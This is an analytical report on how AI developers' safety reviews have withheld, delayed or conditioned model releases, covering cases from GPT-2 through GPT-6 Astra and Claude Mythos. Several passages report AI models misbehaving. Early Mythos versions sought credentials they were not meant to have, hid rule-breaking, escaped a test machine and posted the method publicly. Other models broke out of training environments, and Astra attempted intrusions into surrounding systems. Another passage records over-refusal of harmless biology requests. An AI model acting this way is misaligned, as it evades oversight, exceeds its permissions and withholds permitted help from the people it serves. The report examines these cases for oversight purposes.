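The footnote is useful evidence that Meta was unwilling to release this model without sufficient red-teaming. It does not reveal who decided that the testing was insufficient, or what the testers had found by then. In Meta's published safety ratings, the 34-billion-parameter chat model gave a larger share of unsafe answers than the other three sizes, so lack of time may have been only part of the reason. The decision also had little downside, since users who wanted a Llama 2 chat model could choose a smaller or a larger one.

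Research groups have sometimes announced a model and declined to release it in the same document. Google's researchers did this in May 2022 with Imagen, which generates pictures from written descriptions. They cited the risk of misuse and the social biases in its training data. In June 2023, Meta likewise announced but declined to release Voicebox, a speech generator that can imitate a voice from a short sample.

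Those reasons concerned the harm the models could do, so they are closer to what a launch review considers than Anthropic's reason for holding back Claude. But neither company had announced a launch date, and a research team can publish a paper without planning to build a product. It is hard to know whether the companies would have released Imagen or Voicebox without the safety objection. Google later sold access to newer versions of Imagen, so its refusal, like OpenAI's, applied to one version, not the whole product line.

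### Refusals that nobody announces

Any list of public refusals is probably too short. Developers write system cards for the models they release, but a model they drop usually leaves no public document. Outsiders learn of it only if the company, a reporter or a former employee reveals it. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022 and published its essay explaining the decision in March 2023, just before the release. If it had abandoned Claude, it might never have mentioned the decision.

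Outsiders who calculate a developer's approval rate from public cases will always overestimate it if every release is public and some refusals are not. Suppose a developer finishes 40 models, releases 30 and refuses to release 10 on safety grounds, but only two of the refusals become public. An observer would count 30 releases and two refusals, which gives an approval rate of 94%, when the true rate is 75%.

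The missing cases also make it hard to estimate the total number of refusals from the known ones. Two public refusals would imply a total of two if companies announce every refusal, but about twenty if they announce one in ten. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer.

Companies have reasons not to disclose that they withheld a model. Announcing that a model deceived its testers may alarm customers and investors, and it shows competitors how far the company's research has progressed. It also raises questions about whether staff are still using the model in-house. A small developer has little to gain from announcing that it dropped a model nobody was waiting for.

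When companies disclose that they cancelled a model, they choose cases that reflect well on them, and they can also choose which reason to give. A company may cancel a model because it is slow, expensive to run or no better than a rival's. Some of those models will also have safety problems, which the company can cite instead. Suppose it cancels ten models, eight for purely commercial reasons and two because of safety tests. If it attributes five of the ten to safety, the public list will show five safety refusals when there were only two.

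The list can therefore omit refusals that companies never announced, and it can make companies look too good because it relies on their own accounts. These two errors do not reliably cancel out, since they affect different models. A well-publicized refusal might have been a commercial decision, and the best evidence that a review body works might be a refusal that was never announced, because the company gained no publicity from it.

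The GPT-6.1 Astra case withstands this suspicion better than most. OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following month, Jain named specific faults, and the company had an obvious commercial interest in selling a more capable model. Amodei's account of early Claude depends more on the word of the person who made the decision, although the 2023 essay confirms that the model existed and that Anthropic chose not to deploy it. Neither case shows how many other finished models the two companies have refused to release.

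## Have safety reviews delayed releases?

The clearest public delays, apart from Anthropic's first Claude, are all at OpenAI: GPT-2 in 2019, an open-weight model in 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The 2025 delay is the easiest to measure because Sam Altman confirmed the planned launch week. Companies have also delayed launches in the EU and the UK because of regulators, and the section on boards and governments covers those delays.

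### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared malicious use. It released larger versions in steps and published the full model that November. Researchers at the time usually published a model alongside its paper, so nine months is a fair estimate of the delay. Many academics thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

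OpenAI reopened the argument in March 2025 with a blog post about its approach to safety. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company now said it had been cautious because it expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden leap, and so had treated a weak model as dangerous. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research who had been closely involved in the release, replied that this belief had played no part. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which is how the company says it works today.

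Both sides agree that safety concerns slowed GPT-2's release, but they disagree about whether those concerns were reasonable. The lack of any disaster does not settle the question, because GPT-2 may have been harmless all along or the slow release may have given people time to prepare. Brundage was more worried that if a company comes to see its past caution as a mistake, reviewers may have to prove that harm is imminent before they can hold anything back.

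### The open-weight model of 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice delayed an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The first delay had nothing to do with safety. In June, Altman said the model would not come out that month because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" and needed more time. Without that explanation, outsiders could easily have mistaken the delay for caution.

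The July delay was about safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Altman confirmed the launch had been set for the following week, but said the team needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". He gave no new date. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, added, "This one can't be deprecated". Once people have downloaded a model, OpenAI can't withdraw it as it could one running on its own servers, so a review after release would come too late.

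OpenAI released the model, called gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned launch week began on 14 July. Altman mentioned only safety as a reason for the delay, but competition may have contributed. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released a strong open-weight model called Kimi K2 in the same week as Altman's July announcement, and OpenAI might have wanted time to respond.

The main safety question was what criminals could do with the model after retraining it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to find out by retraining it themselves. They trained the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. They then used reinforcement learning to make it as good as they could at weapons-related biology tasks, using a web browser, and at hacking exercises, using coding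 tools.

Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold in both areas. It did slightly better in biology than other open-weight models, but not by enough to add much to what was already available. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model had not reached High capability in either area.

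OpenAI also asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on fixing failed laboratory procedures and added a new test of that skill that could not have leaked into the training data.

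OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. The first was to give the model several attempts at every test and count the best one. OpenAI did this for only some tests because it expected little gain from doing so on the rest. The second was to drop a biology benchmark that might contain many faulty questions. OpenAI kept the benchmark to compare results with those of earlier models. The third was to report results against thresholds set in advance for how much extra danger from retraining would be unacceptable, but OpenAI preferred to make an overall judgment.

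With such a threshold, outsiders would have known what result would have stopped the release. The case is good evidence that OpenAI would wait about three weeks for tests and that outside reviewers could improve those tests. Without a threshold, it is weaker evidence that the company would have withheld the model if the results had been worse. The tests gave no reason to change the model, so the review's only known effect on the release itself was to delay it.

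### GPT-6 Astra

Astra's tests did find a reason to make changes, but only one of the two problems that slowed its release came from evaluating Astra itself.

After the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's training. It also stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. Astra was not involved in the break-in, and OpenAI would presumably have taken these steps even if Astra had passed every test.

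The second problem was Astra's own ability at cyberattacks. On the evening of 6 August, after several days of testing, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out a Critical level of ability. The company paused the work on Astra that did not meet the company's new security rules and began monitoring all internal use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the earlier two-week pause in training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any part of its development over safety. A large share of the work on Astra was still on hold at the time of the disclosure, and OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

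The company restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release. The launch began two days later.

OpenAI's full *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a little more detail about the decision than the release-day summary did. According to the card, the internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The card doesn't make clear whether the group simply recommended release or asked for something more.

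OpenAI released Astra in stages. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that a limited set of organizations in Daybreak, the company's program for cyber defenders, got it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking abilities much more tightly. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a small group of testers, including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, had full access to them. Other vetted defenders would get wider access later through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

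When OpenAI tested requests to write a working demonstration of a software flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of them under its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Ordinary customers could therefore buy Astra in September but use very little of the ability that had caused the delay.

### How long did Astra wait?

OpenAI had not announced a launch date for Astra, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay. It was 24 days if OpenAI had planned to launch on 10 August, or two days if the planned date was 1 September.

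Astra was probably not ready to launch when it was first announced on 7 August, because OpenAI was still testing what Astra could do. The 27 days from then to the release therefore probably overstate the delay. A two-week pause in training can delay a launch by less than two weeks if staff use the time to prepare safeguards they would otherwise have built later, or by more if they need extra time to get the training going again.

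Forlini quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the release was late by "a certain number of weeks", first because work had stopped after the Hugging Face break-in and then because the company took extra time to make sure the launch was safe. By this account, only the second part of the delay resulted from assessing Astra. The company did not say how long either part lasted.

There is fairly good evidence, however, that the release was delayed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying on 7 August that OpenAI had informed the administration of its "plans to delay the release". OpenAI had therefore disclosed the delay almost four weeks before the launch, when it could not yet know how the wait would look afterwards. To plan a delay, it must also have had at least a rough release date in mind.

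A server shortage in August could also explain the delay, but OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September despite being short of servers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. It could also have launched a few weeks earlier and limited subscriptions then.

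Only OpenAI's internal schedule could settle the question. An auditor would want the planned launch date and the list of unfinished work as they stood before the Hugging Face incident and on 6 August.

### What changed while Astra waited?

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous top model, to show how much its safeguards had improved. The biology figures come from tests by SecureBio.

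| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused disguised requests for help with cyberattacks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the task | 56% | 0% |
| Refused harmful biology requests | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Answered harmless biology requests | 99% | 95.3% |

In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior. One drawback is that Astra refused more harmless biology requests than Sol did (last row of the table).

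These improvements are large, but they do not measure the effect of the delay. We would need to compare Astra's results from early August with its results from September. Some of the gains must predate the delay, because OpenAI attributes part of Astra's better behavior to changes in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Astra might already have scored far better than Sol in early August.

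The new monitoring is easier to connect to the delay. On 7 August, OpenAI extended monitoring to all internal use of Astra with tools, and it then built a similar system for customers. The customer version checks an agent's reasoning and actions as it works and can stop the task. OpenAI wrote that using Astra internally had shaped these safeguards, so some of them probably would not have existed in the same form if Astra had launched earlier.

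The fall from 56% to zero should also be interpreted with caution. OpenAI based that test on the Hugging Face incident and ran it without the usual protections. Six days after the launch, it added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, found the sudden drop discouraging. In comments quoted by Transformer, an AI news publication, he said it looked as if OpenAI had covered up specific faults without fixing their cause.

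Transformer called the launch irresponsible, and its main objection was that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI had itself reported this decline in monitorability on release day. It had also, in effect, already responded to the objection by saying that it relies mainly on training a model to behave well, with monitoring as an additional layer, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

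The objection is serious for anyone who credits the review with protecting the public. OpenAI spent August strengthening its monitoring and then released a model on which monitoring worked less well. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said at the launch that the company would stop scaling up its models if this decline went beyond "a certain level", but he did not say what that level was. OpenAI's decision later that month to drop GPT-6.1 Astra shows that it will sometimes refuse to release a model that is worse than the last one, but it does little to help predict how much loss of monitoring the company would accept.

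### Pauses in training

News reports in 2026 often used "pause" for both training and releases, but a company can stop training a future model and still launch one it has already finished. Anthropic did both at the end of the summer.

Anthropic revealed around 1 September that it had paused some AI training. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after disclosing three incidents in July, and had briefly stopped its own tests. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a new monitoring tool. Most of this training had resumed by the announcement, but some high-risk environments remained closed.

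Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at about the same time. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* suggests that Fable 5.1 had probably finished training some time earlier and had spent the last few weeks being cleared for release. On that view, Anthropic had no reason to hold it back unless the incidents had revealed a new problem with that model. The pause may still have delayed other things, because Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and its product teams stopped developing new features.

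OpenAI announced another pause on 25 September, this time in training its latest models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after the company said it was reviewing unexpected behavior by its agents on federal websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) cites an OpenAI incident report that connects the pause to a different event, on 20 September, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap it had found in the network filtering.

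The pause lasted about four weeks. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the company's stronger containment, and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training had restarted. OpenAI published an update to two smaller models, Sol and Luna, during the pause, and released its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, 25 days after the pause ended. The flagship might have come out earlier without the pause, but OpenAI had not announced a release date for it.

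Both companies paused because something had gone wrong during testing or training, not because a review had held back a product submitted for approval. The pauses show that the companies will give up research time after an incident, at least for a few weeks, but they are little evidence of whether a launch review would delay a finished model that had caused no incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

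Altman also discussed a voluntary joint pause with rival developers at a staff meeting in September. Siddiqui's report describes a proposal, so it is not evidence that a pause took place.

Anthropic's latest announcement is harder to classify because news reports describe it differently. On 30 November Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that the company will delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports instead that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models.

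If Eadicicco is right, this could become the broadest release delay so far, because it would cover any advanced model Anthropic finishes. If Anthropic has delayed only training, the effect on customers will depend on when it would otherwise have launched the model. Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. A pause without an incident is better evidence of foresight than the earlier pauses, but it is too soon to know whether Anthropic will keep to it.

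### Launches that left little time for testing

Companies have also been accused of cutting safety tests short to meet a launch date. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that could talk and interpret images, on 13 May 2024, five months after it published its first Preparedness Framework. That July the Washington Post reported that staff had felt pressure to rush the framework's tests for catastrophic risks and had finished them in about a week. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

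OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness staff told the Post that the tests were sufficient but that the company should not work that way again. OpenAI may well be right about GPT-4o, which was much less capable than today's models. The party is still a bad sign for the review, because it suggests that managers expected approval before they had the results. A team given a week to finish its tests would have found it hard to ask for a second.

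In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, whereas GPT-4's testers had about six months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

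Automation explains some of the difference. In one expert-supervised test, Astra took 29 hours to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser, and another 12 to adapt its attack to the official version. Human specialists could not have completed a comparable test so quickly. Testing can therefore be short without being careless, particularly if the testers already know what they are looking for. A short testing period is a bigger problem for discoveries like the one the GPT-4 tester described, which nobody had thought to write a test for.

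Some of Astra's outside testers also ran short of time, even though OpenAI had postponed the launch by some number of weeks for safety reasons. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent before the launch. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that limited testing time had reduced the depth of the analysis.

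## Have reviews attached conditions to a release?

A review body that finds a serious problem will usually approve the release with conditions, because a refusal wastes much of what the company spent on the model and approval without changes leaves the danger in place. The danger also tends to come from a small share of uses, such as weapons research or hacking, so a filter or a list of permitted customers can remove much of the risk while keeping most of the sales. Where a review is working, conditional approvals should far outnumber refusals.

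Conditions are also the easiest outcome to fake, because even a sham refusal keeps a product off the market, while a sham condition changes nothing. The company usually writes its own conditions, so it can choose things it already planned to do, or word them so loosely that nobody could break them.

An outsider can judge a condition by asking whether it burdened the developer, whether the developer met it before launch, and whether anyone checked. The burden matters because a developer might well have made an easy change without any review. An easy change can still protect people, but it is little evidence that the reviewers could have imposed a demanding one. Timing matters because withdrawing a product that customers rely on is harder than holding back a new one. A check counts only if the person making it can report a failure and the failure would stop the launch.

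### A binding condition and a token one

Suppose a company wants to sell a model that knows a great deal about viruses, and its review board is choosing between two conditions:

- The team will keep strengthening its biological safeguards and will monitor for misuse after launch.
- The team may not open general sales until an outside laboratory has spent 300 hours attacking the model's filter with 20 listed questions and has obtained full answers to no more than one. Until then, only 40 named hospitals and universities may use the model.

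The monitoring condition is a token one because the team monitors all its products anyway, the condition has no deadline, and no test result would count as breaking it. The laboratory condition may cost the team weeks of sales, and the team has to meet it before the general launch. If the laboratory gets full answers to three questions, everyone involved knows that the model can't go on sale yet.

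Even the laboratory condition might not constrain the release. If the laboratory had run the same test a month earlier and the filter had passed, the board would only be recording a result it already knew. The condition would also constrain little if the company could change "no more than one" to "no more than four" after a bad result. An auditor would therefore need to know when the board set the condition, what the test results were at the time, and whether anyone later changed the wording.

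### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and earlier models had needed only level 2 (ASL-2). A model needed level 3 (ASL-3) if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

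ASL-3 included a deployment standard and a security standard. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the deployment standard required the model to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections. Its main defense was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check prompts and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous material. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

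Anthropic also used more powerful classifiers to detect jailbreaks afterwards, and it paid outside researchers to report new ones. It aimed to fix each jailbreak within days or weeks. Customers with a legitimate need, such as some scientists, could apply for exemptions from some of the blocking if their organization passed a check.

The security standard was meant to stop people from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who had them could run Claude without any filters. The standard covered criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not government programs that specifically targeted Anthropic. The company added more than 100 security controls. For example, employees who need access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data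 could leave the computers that hold the weights, because stealing them would require copying a very large amount of data.

### The evidence on Opus 4

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), one internal team tested the model and wrote a report, and another reviewed and criticized the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then made the decision. They kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model launched at the same time, at ASL-2.

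| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in people's weapons plans | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First virology task | Below 50% rules out the ability; above 80% indicates it | 83% | 55% |
| Second virology task | Same as above | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

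For the test in the first row, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% without Claude and 63% with Opus 4, and every participant made critical errors.

The improvement was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable, so this trial alone would have allowed Opus 4 to launch under ASL-2. But Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rely on. The groups were small, and each average had a margin of ±13 percentage points. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists had also found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, and the model scored above the upper threshold on one virology task.

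The decision on Sonnet 4 was closer than its rating suggests. Both of its virology scores fell between the two thresholds, where Anthropic's method calls for further evaluation. Anthropic relied on the weaker result in the planning trial and on Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 performed much like its predecessor. That was reasonable, but a company in more of a hurry could have interpreted the evidence on Opus 4 just as generously.

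### Did ASL-3 bind Anthropic?

ASL-3 put some burden on Anthropic. The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Under the security standard, 5–10% of employees were expected to work on security, and 5.2% did.

Most of the deployment safeguards were ready before launch. Anthropic had invited outside researchers to attack the classifiers while they were guarding an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This and other testing exposed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic found fixes for them. The security work was less complete. Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary and said it was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls.

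Besides the outside researchers who attacked the classifiers, outside auditors examined an early design of the security controls and suggested improvements. But Anthropic itself decided whether it had met the two standards. Its policy promised an outside review about once a year, but Anthropic limited that review to whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the results were good.

The final decision in May may not have changed much. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had already decided to use the stronger protections for its next top model, even if tests did not show they were necessary. Anthropic said this anticipatory compliance, as it may be called, gave it time to develop and refine the protections before it needed them. Even if the May meeting approved Opus 4 exactly as staff submitted it, without the policy staff might have built the classifiers later or not at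 all.

### The change to the security standard

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, meaning anyone who had continuing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

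As soon as Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections, critics objected that the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff, and that Anthropic had not disclosed how many people it covered. The standard still covered criminal hackers, who often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company vulnerable to its own employees may be vulnerable to hackers too. The critics also suspected that Anthropic had changed the standard because it could not meet the old one, although they accepted that temporary measures might have kept the company in compliance.

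Anthropic had given its reasons in the policy's change log before the criticism appeared. It argued that the main danger from biological weapons was that large numbers of people would get unfiltered access to a model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It said few employees would be capable of stealing the model, so they added little to the risk. Anthropic described the change as a "minor revision".

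The argument about jailbreaks is sensible but incomplete, because one employee is enough to steal the weights, and anyone who has them can share them with any number of people. The critics added that a thief might want the model for a reason unrelated to weapons, and that the model could then spread widely.

The argument also does not explain the timing. If Anthropic had failed to meet the standard, its own policy would have required it to put temporary measures in place that gave equivalent protection or, if it could not, to delete the weights. So the company had a strong reason to make sure the standard was one it could meet. But it also published a marked-up comparison of the two versions, which let outsiders see exactly what had changed.

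Anthropic's policy also required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a company spokesperson pointed to this process when a journalist asked about a different weakened commitment. The process guards against one executive quietly rewriting the rules, but it does not show whether Anthropic met the old standard on 13 May, the day before the change.

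The dispute continued under the narrower standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that employees of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, whose computers run Claude, do not count as Anthropic's insiders, so the standard still requires protection against them. An Anthropic employee replied that, as far as they knew, the company was highly protected against people at partner organizations who had physical access to the machines but no permission to use the weights. An outside auditor would have to inspect the cloud companies' controls to settle the dispute.

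ASL-3 was therefore a real condition, and the evidence is much better for its deployment standard than for its security standard. Apollo Research advised against releasing an early version of Opus 4 because of a different problem, which the next section covers.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High ability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI was taking a precaution. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish.

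Paying ChatGPT customers could use the model from the first day, but OpenAI restricted riskier security work through its Trusted Access for Cyber program. Individuals had to verify their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed a more permissive model had to apply to an invitation-only program. OpenAI could automatically send suspicious requests from other users to an older, less capable model.

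These conditions were much looser than the limits OpenAI later put on GPT-6 Astra, and they probably did the company little harm. Most programmers never needed the program, and the security professionals who did could get access by proving who they were. OpenAI introduced the program alongside the model.

The program's checks are its weak point. An identity check confirms who a customer is but not what they intend to do, so a criminal with a genuine passport could pass, although he would be easier to trace afterwards. OpenAI also ran the program itself, so outsiders could not easily tell how many applicants it rejected or how often its systems missed a dangerous request.

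### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic imposed a much stricter condition in April 2026, when it decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it gave the model to partners in a program called Project Glasswing, for use only in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the partners, and reports that about 40 more organizations responsible for critical software also got access.

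The reason was the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with little human help. Anthropic also tested it on known flaws in Firefox, with some of the browser's usual defenses removed. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had exploited those flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview could do so reliably. In an outside test, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed in a simulation of industrial equipment.

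Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, so its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, as the company stated in a footnote. Its leaders deserve credit for doing more than the policy demanded, but their decision is not evidence that the policy works as a constraint. Because the restriction was voluntary, they can lift it whenever they like.

Inside the program, Anthropic monitored for misuse but did not block it. It used classifiers to look for clearly prohibited work, such as building computer worms, and for work that could be either defensive or criminal, such as writing exploits. Blocking those requests would have stopped defenders from testing their own systems. Protection against misuse therefore depended mostly on Anthropic choosing trustworthy partners.

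The restriction kept Anthropic from selling its most capable model to the public for about two months. In June, it began selling a model of this class to the public at twice the price of its Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic therefore probably lost a large amount of sales, although publicity and closer ties with major technology companies made up for some of the loss.

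A limit on access is easier to verify than a filter, because anyone can confirm that the model is not for sale. The condition also applied from the first day. But only Anthropic and its partners could tell whether the partners used the model only for defensive work.

### The review before internal use

Anthropic also reviewed Mythos Preview before letting its own staff use it widely. Previously, employees could start using a new model as soon as its test results during training looked good enough. This time, Anthropic kept the model out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours while staff from its alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen sets of tests. They combined their findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. The teams found no sign that the model was pursuing harmful goals of its own, and employees got access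 on 24 February.

The review missed the worst behavior. In later use and testing, early versions of the model searched for passwords and other credentials they were not supposed to have, and in rare cases tried to hide that they had broken a rule. When a tester asked one version to escape from a closed test computer, it did, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another version posted internal material publicly against an employee's wishes. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them.

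Anthropic blamed the design of the review for some of these misses. Its automated tests were poor at imitating the long working sessions in which the problems appeared. The worst behaviors were rare, so testers needed many sessions to see them. Keeping the test group small limited the harm the model could do, but also the variety of work it attempted. With only 24 hours, staff concentrated on the most obvious failures.

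This review could stop internal use of the model, because nobody could use it in the coding agents until the leaders lifted the block. The delay was only a day. The review also shows that a check before launch can still be too weak to find the problems it is meant to catch. Anthropic found these problems before any general release and changed the model's training in response. It said it would repeat the exercise with future models and test them in more realistic conditions.

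### Wider access to Mythos-class models

Anthropic widened access in stages. On 2 June it invited about 150 more organizations, each of which had to meet entry requirements. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted.

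In April, Anthropic said that wider access would depend on better safeguards. In June, it announced that the safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". The danger remained, however, and Axios reports that in recent tests Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows.

In the June release, Anthropic still reserved the less restricted version for vetted organizations. It also accepted safeguards on Fable 5 that it admitted were stricter than ideal, even though they sometimes blocked harmless requests, which annoys paying customers. These choices count against the reasonable suspicion that two months of lost sales had made Anthropic less strict.

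The less restricted models have stayed under tighter control. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to the intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, as limited to a small set of vetted organizations. Anthropic has since divided its security program into three levels of access, and it invites security teams to apply for the one that suits their work (Anthropic, 2026). The US government also affected who could use these models (see the section on boards and governments).

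Anthropic set the condition for a general release and also decided that it had met that condition. Outsiders had no threshold set in advance against which to judge the decision, such as the number of hours an expert attacker should need to get past the safeguards. The same was true of OpenAI's open-weight model in 2025.

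## What happened when reviewers objected?

Reviewers and executives seem to have agreed about most of the launches described above. Disagreements are more revealing because they show whether a company will change its plans for a reviewer it thinks is wrong. Outsiders rarely see recorded dissent, meaning a reviewer's objection that someone wrote down, whether or not it succeeded. The main public cases are Google's Bard, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, an early version of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT's adult mode. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 is also relevant because it may affect whether reviewers object at all.

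### Google Bard

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023. Shortly before, two members of its responsible innovation group, which checks products against the company's AI principles, wrote a risk evaluation that recommended against releasing it yet. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that the group's head, Jen Gennai, had removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) also reports that Gennai overruled the evaluation.

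Gennai gave a different account. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions in the analysis and added more risks to it. She told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

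Both accounts could be largely true. Gennai could have added risks to the list and also deleted the recommendation, and what she told the Times would be a reason for deleting it. In that case, the document the leaders read listed the risks but left out the reviewers' judgment that Bard was not ready.

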